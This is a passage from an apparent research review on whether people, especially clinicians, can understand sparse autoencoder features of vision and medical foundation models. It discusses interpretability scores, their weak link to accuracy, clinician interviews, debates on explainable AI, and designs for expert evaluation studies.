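People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but they were often wrong, and DINOv2 came last on clicks and agreement. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues had warned of this problem in medicine, using the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that an explanation leaves. Studies that ask people only for their impressions can't detect this problem. For example, DINOv2 might do well on the test in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), in which 16 students rated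 each feature as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable.

### Capability and interpretability

Colin and colleagues then correlated the three interpretability scores with performance on three tasks and with several other properties of the models. The table gives their rank correlations.

| Property of the model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
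| Accuracy at outlining objects and regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at telling which parts belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| How locally the features fire | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Match with human judgements of broad similarity (THINGS data) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The same (Levels data) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match with human judgements of fine similarity (NIGHTS data) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
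| The same (Levels data) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

None of the nine correlations with task performance is significant, but six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that capability and interpretability are "largely orthogonal". As with the six ECG models, a correlation must be about 0.89 or stronger to be significant, and a rough 95% interval around −0.48 runs from −0.93 to 0.54. If the true correlation were −0.7, a study of this size would detect it less than one time in five. The correlations in the first two rows are all negative, so a moderate trade-off between capability and interpretability remains possible.

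A comparison between individual models is more convincing. DINOv2 and SigLIP classify photographs about as accurately as CLIP, but people scored about 8 points lower when locating these two models' features than when locating CLIP's. Models with similar accuracy can differ a good deal in how understandable their features are, as the toy example of the rotated representation suggests.

The positive findings need the same caution. With six models and no ties, the four highest possible rank correlations are 0.83, 0.89, 0.94 and 1. The reported 0.91 and 0.99 must therefore involve ties or be a different kind of correlation. The values of 0.82 to 0.85 fall below the threshold if they are rank correlations.

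Locality is still the best predictor in the study. Colin and colleagues measure it on heatmaps with $n$ pixels by

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

This score is 0 if the feature fires equally everywhere and 1 if it fires on a single pixel. On a heatmap of 10,000 pixels, a feature that fires equally on 100 of them scores 0.91, and one that fires equally on 2,500 scores 0.51. The proposed reason for the correlation is plausible, since a small hot area shows people what to look at. But the heatmap method behind the score also produces the explanations people see and the answer key for their clicks, so part of the correlation could come from the method.

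Locality may be a poor goal for medical models. Scarring can run through both lungs, and atrial fibrillation usually lasts for a whole ECG. A feature that correctly tracked either one would score low on locality.

Models with better reconstruction or greater stability across seeds did not have more understandable features. Ranking the six models by how well their SAEs reconstruct the representation nearly reverses their ranking by plausibility, with a correlation of −0.94. (This figure was calculated from the published averages. The paper notes only that reconstruction does not explain the results.) SigLIP had the best reconstruction, with an $R^2$ of 0.90, but the least plausible descriptions. DINOv2 had the largest share of features that reappeared in a second run, 84% at a lenient cosine threshold of 0.5, but the lowest click score.

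### A different result in pathology

Medical models do show a link between accuracy and features when both are measured on the same concepts. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) compared eight pathology models and three general vision models using tissue where another instrument had recorded gene activity. Because certain genes mark certain cell types, they could check whether a group of SAE features fired where a cell type was present but not for other types.

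They also trained ordinary probes to predict the same cell types from the full representation. The two rankings of the 11 models agreed closely, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.82. General models came last in both, which explains some of the agreement, but $\tau$ is still 0.71 among the eight pathology models alone.

The six ECG models showed a similar pattern, though the evidence for it was weaker. A model's accuracy at predicting cell types is therefore some evidence of whether its features follow cell types, but less evidence of whether a person would understand them. Vilars and colleagues did not test whether people understood the features.

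### What clinicians say they need

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews about what would help clinicians at work, rather than results from laboratory tasks such as locating or naming a feature. The ten clinicians worked at a children's hospital in Toronto, six in intensive care and four in the emergency department. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

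The clinicians saw explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables drove the prediction, for the individual patient and in general, so they could compare them with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and, in intensive care, what change in the patient had triggered the alarm. Overall accuracy was not enough, but they could accept a model that sometimes failed if they understood why. They liked seeing examples of similar patients for diagnosis, but not when they had only minutes to act.

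From the interviews, Tonekaboni and colleagues derived three criteria for a good explanation, each of which bears on SAE features.

- It should suit the setting. A feature that detects a patient's age adds nothing if every possible next step is the same at all ages.
- It should inform what the clinician does next, such as ordering a test or checking on the patient.
- It should be consistent. It should change when the prediction changes, but not because of an arbitrary choice in the method. An explanation that lists different features after someone retrains the SAE with another seed fails this criterion.

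The ten people interviewed were a small and unusual sample. They all came from one hospital, most were already familiar with such tools, and they were responding to imaginary systems. Their answers are better evidence of what clinicians ask for than of what would improve their decisions.

### Can an explanation justify one decision?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) question whether clinicians can use current explanations in this way. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's behaviour across many patients. But they argue that, for a single patient, the user often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and has to rely on intuition.

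When a heatmap highlights a kidney, the clinician recognises the kidney and assumes that the model did too, but the model may have responded to something else in the same place. Heatmaps can also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports a study in which heatmaps consistently located disease on chest X-rays less well than radiologists did.

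In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that this objection applies mostly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, but a variable in a health record, such as blood glucose, has a clear meaning. If an explanation names glucose and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether these are sensible reasons and may notice a fault that affects other patients too.

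Other critics say that medicine should rely on clinical trials, since doctors already use drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace trials but argue that medicine can use both, since explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before spending years on a trial. They also point out that hospitals do require specialist knowledge for other complex tools, such as radiography machines.

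For images, SAE features could supply the missing vocabulary, so that a doctor reads "fluid around the lung" instead of looking at a coloured patch. This helps only if the name is right, and a doctor may find a wrong name harder to doubt than a vague patch. For health records, SAE features remove some of the clarity that Cinà and colleagues rely on, because a feature that combines twenty diagnosis codes has no agreed meaning. In both cases, researchers can test the critics' objection by checking whether clinicians can tell correct names from incorrect ones.

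### Medical experts as judges

A few recent studies have shown experts features or similar parts of biomedical models. The closest to a real test is *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies a model that retrieves medical texts. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and judged whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, with an AUROC of 0.92. In all three errors, the feature fired when the experts expected it not to.

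This shows that experts can use a good description to predict a feature's behaviour. The study drew its 30 features from the 60 that had scored best on interpretability, so the result can't be used to estimate how many features have good descriptions. The 95% interval for the experts' accuracy is also wide, from about 74% to 97%, because there were so few passages.

*Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) drew its features at random. An immunology expert tried to interpret 20 SAE features and 20 single neurons per model without knowing which were which. The SAE features were easier to interpret, but nearly half of them had no clear meaning in either the expert's review or an automated comparison with known gene pathways. Because only one expert took part, the study can't show whether other experts would agree.

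In *Pathway-Structured Privileged Distillation for Deployable Computational Pathology* (2026), a senior clinician used preset criteria to audit parts of a model for breast cancer slides. The clinician found moderate but somewhat ambiguous support for one part's supposed link to cell division. In a failed prediction, several of the patches that the model weighted most were background or nearly blank. This fault is easy to see, and an accuracy score would not explain it.

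Pathologists can also supply the names before anyone looks at the features. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used prostate samples on which three pathologists had outlined gland patterns. They trained an SAE so that some of its features would predict the share of these pathologists who had marked each spot, which gave names to 69 of its 2,048 features.

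The features named for the most severe growth pattern matched the markings of up to six pathologists on new samples without retraining, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.92. Removing the named features eliminated 49 to 98% of the grading network's predictions of the corresponding pattern. Removing equally active random features had less effect in all 20 attempts. This is strong evidence that the network uses the named features, though their match with the pathologists' categories results partly from training. No pathologist had to guess what a feature meant, so the study doesn't measure whether pathologists understand the features.

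### A clinician version of the two tasks

Both of Colin and colleagues' tasks would work with clinicians. A radiologist could click on a scan, and a cardiologist could mark the moment and lead of an ECG where a feature should fire. The original study took its 377 participants 10 to 13 minutes each, or roughly 60 to 80 hours in total. That much of clinicians' time would be expensive but possible to get.

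Prior knowledge would be the main difficulty. A radiologist shown a chest X-ray with an obvious tumour will click on the tumour regardless of the explanation, and will often be right. Some participants should therefore see the new image with no explanation, and others with the explanation of a different feature. Participants given the correct explanation would show that they had understood the feature only if they did better than both of these groups. The images should also include cases where findings that usually occur together, such as collapsed lungs and chest drains, appear separately.

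The answer key needs more care than in the original study. Researchers should check each heatmap by blanking out the highlighted area and measuring whether the feature's activation falls. For descriptions, general image-text models may not distinguish two similar lung diseases, and a language model may rate "fluid on the left" and "fluid on the right" as nearly the same. A safer test is to have a second clinician use each description to predict which new patients activate the feature, as in *Explanations that Transfer*.

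Clinicians also disagree with one another, and *To explain or not to explain?* notes that in some cases there may be no truth they all accept. If two pathologists outline the same glands differently, a third who interprets a feature can't be expected to match both. The study would have to measure this disagreement separately, so that it doesn't count against the model.

The choice of features matters as much as the choice of people. Features should be sampled at random, because a sample of the best ones would not show how much of a dictionary clinicians can understand. The test should also include features from an untrained dictionary for comparison. *SAE-Audit* (2026) reports that in a language model that predicts the outcome of clinical trials, SAE features detected 58 expert-annotated attributes well, compared with 19 for random features and 5 for single neurons. Using slides from several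 scanners would also help, because a pathologist might give a convincing biological name to a feature that responds to the scanner, like those that Witte and colleagues found.

A study relating understanding to accuracy would need many more models. It would take about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Few medical fields have that many foundation models, but researchers could add versions of one model trained for different lengths of time or on different data.

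Neither task tests whether the features help clinicians decide if they should believe an unexpected alarm, which is the use the clinicians in Toronto had in mind. To test this, researchers could show clinicians correct and incorrect predictions, with and without the features behind them, and count how often they reject the incorrect ones. The features could make clinicians better or worse at this, since *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make incorrect predictions harder to recognise.
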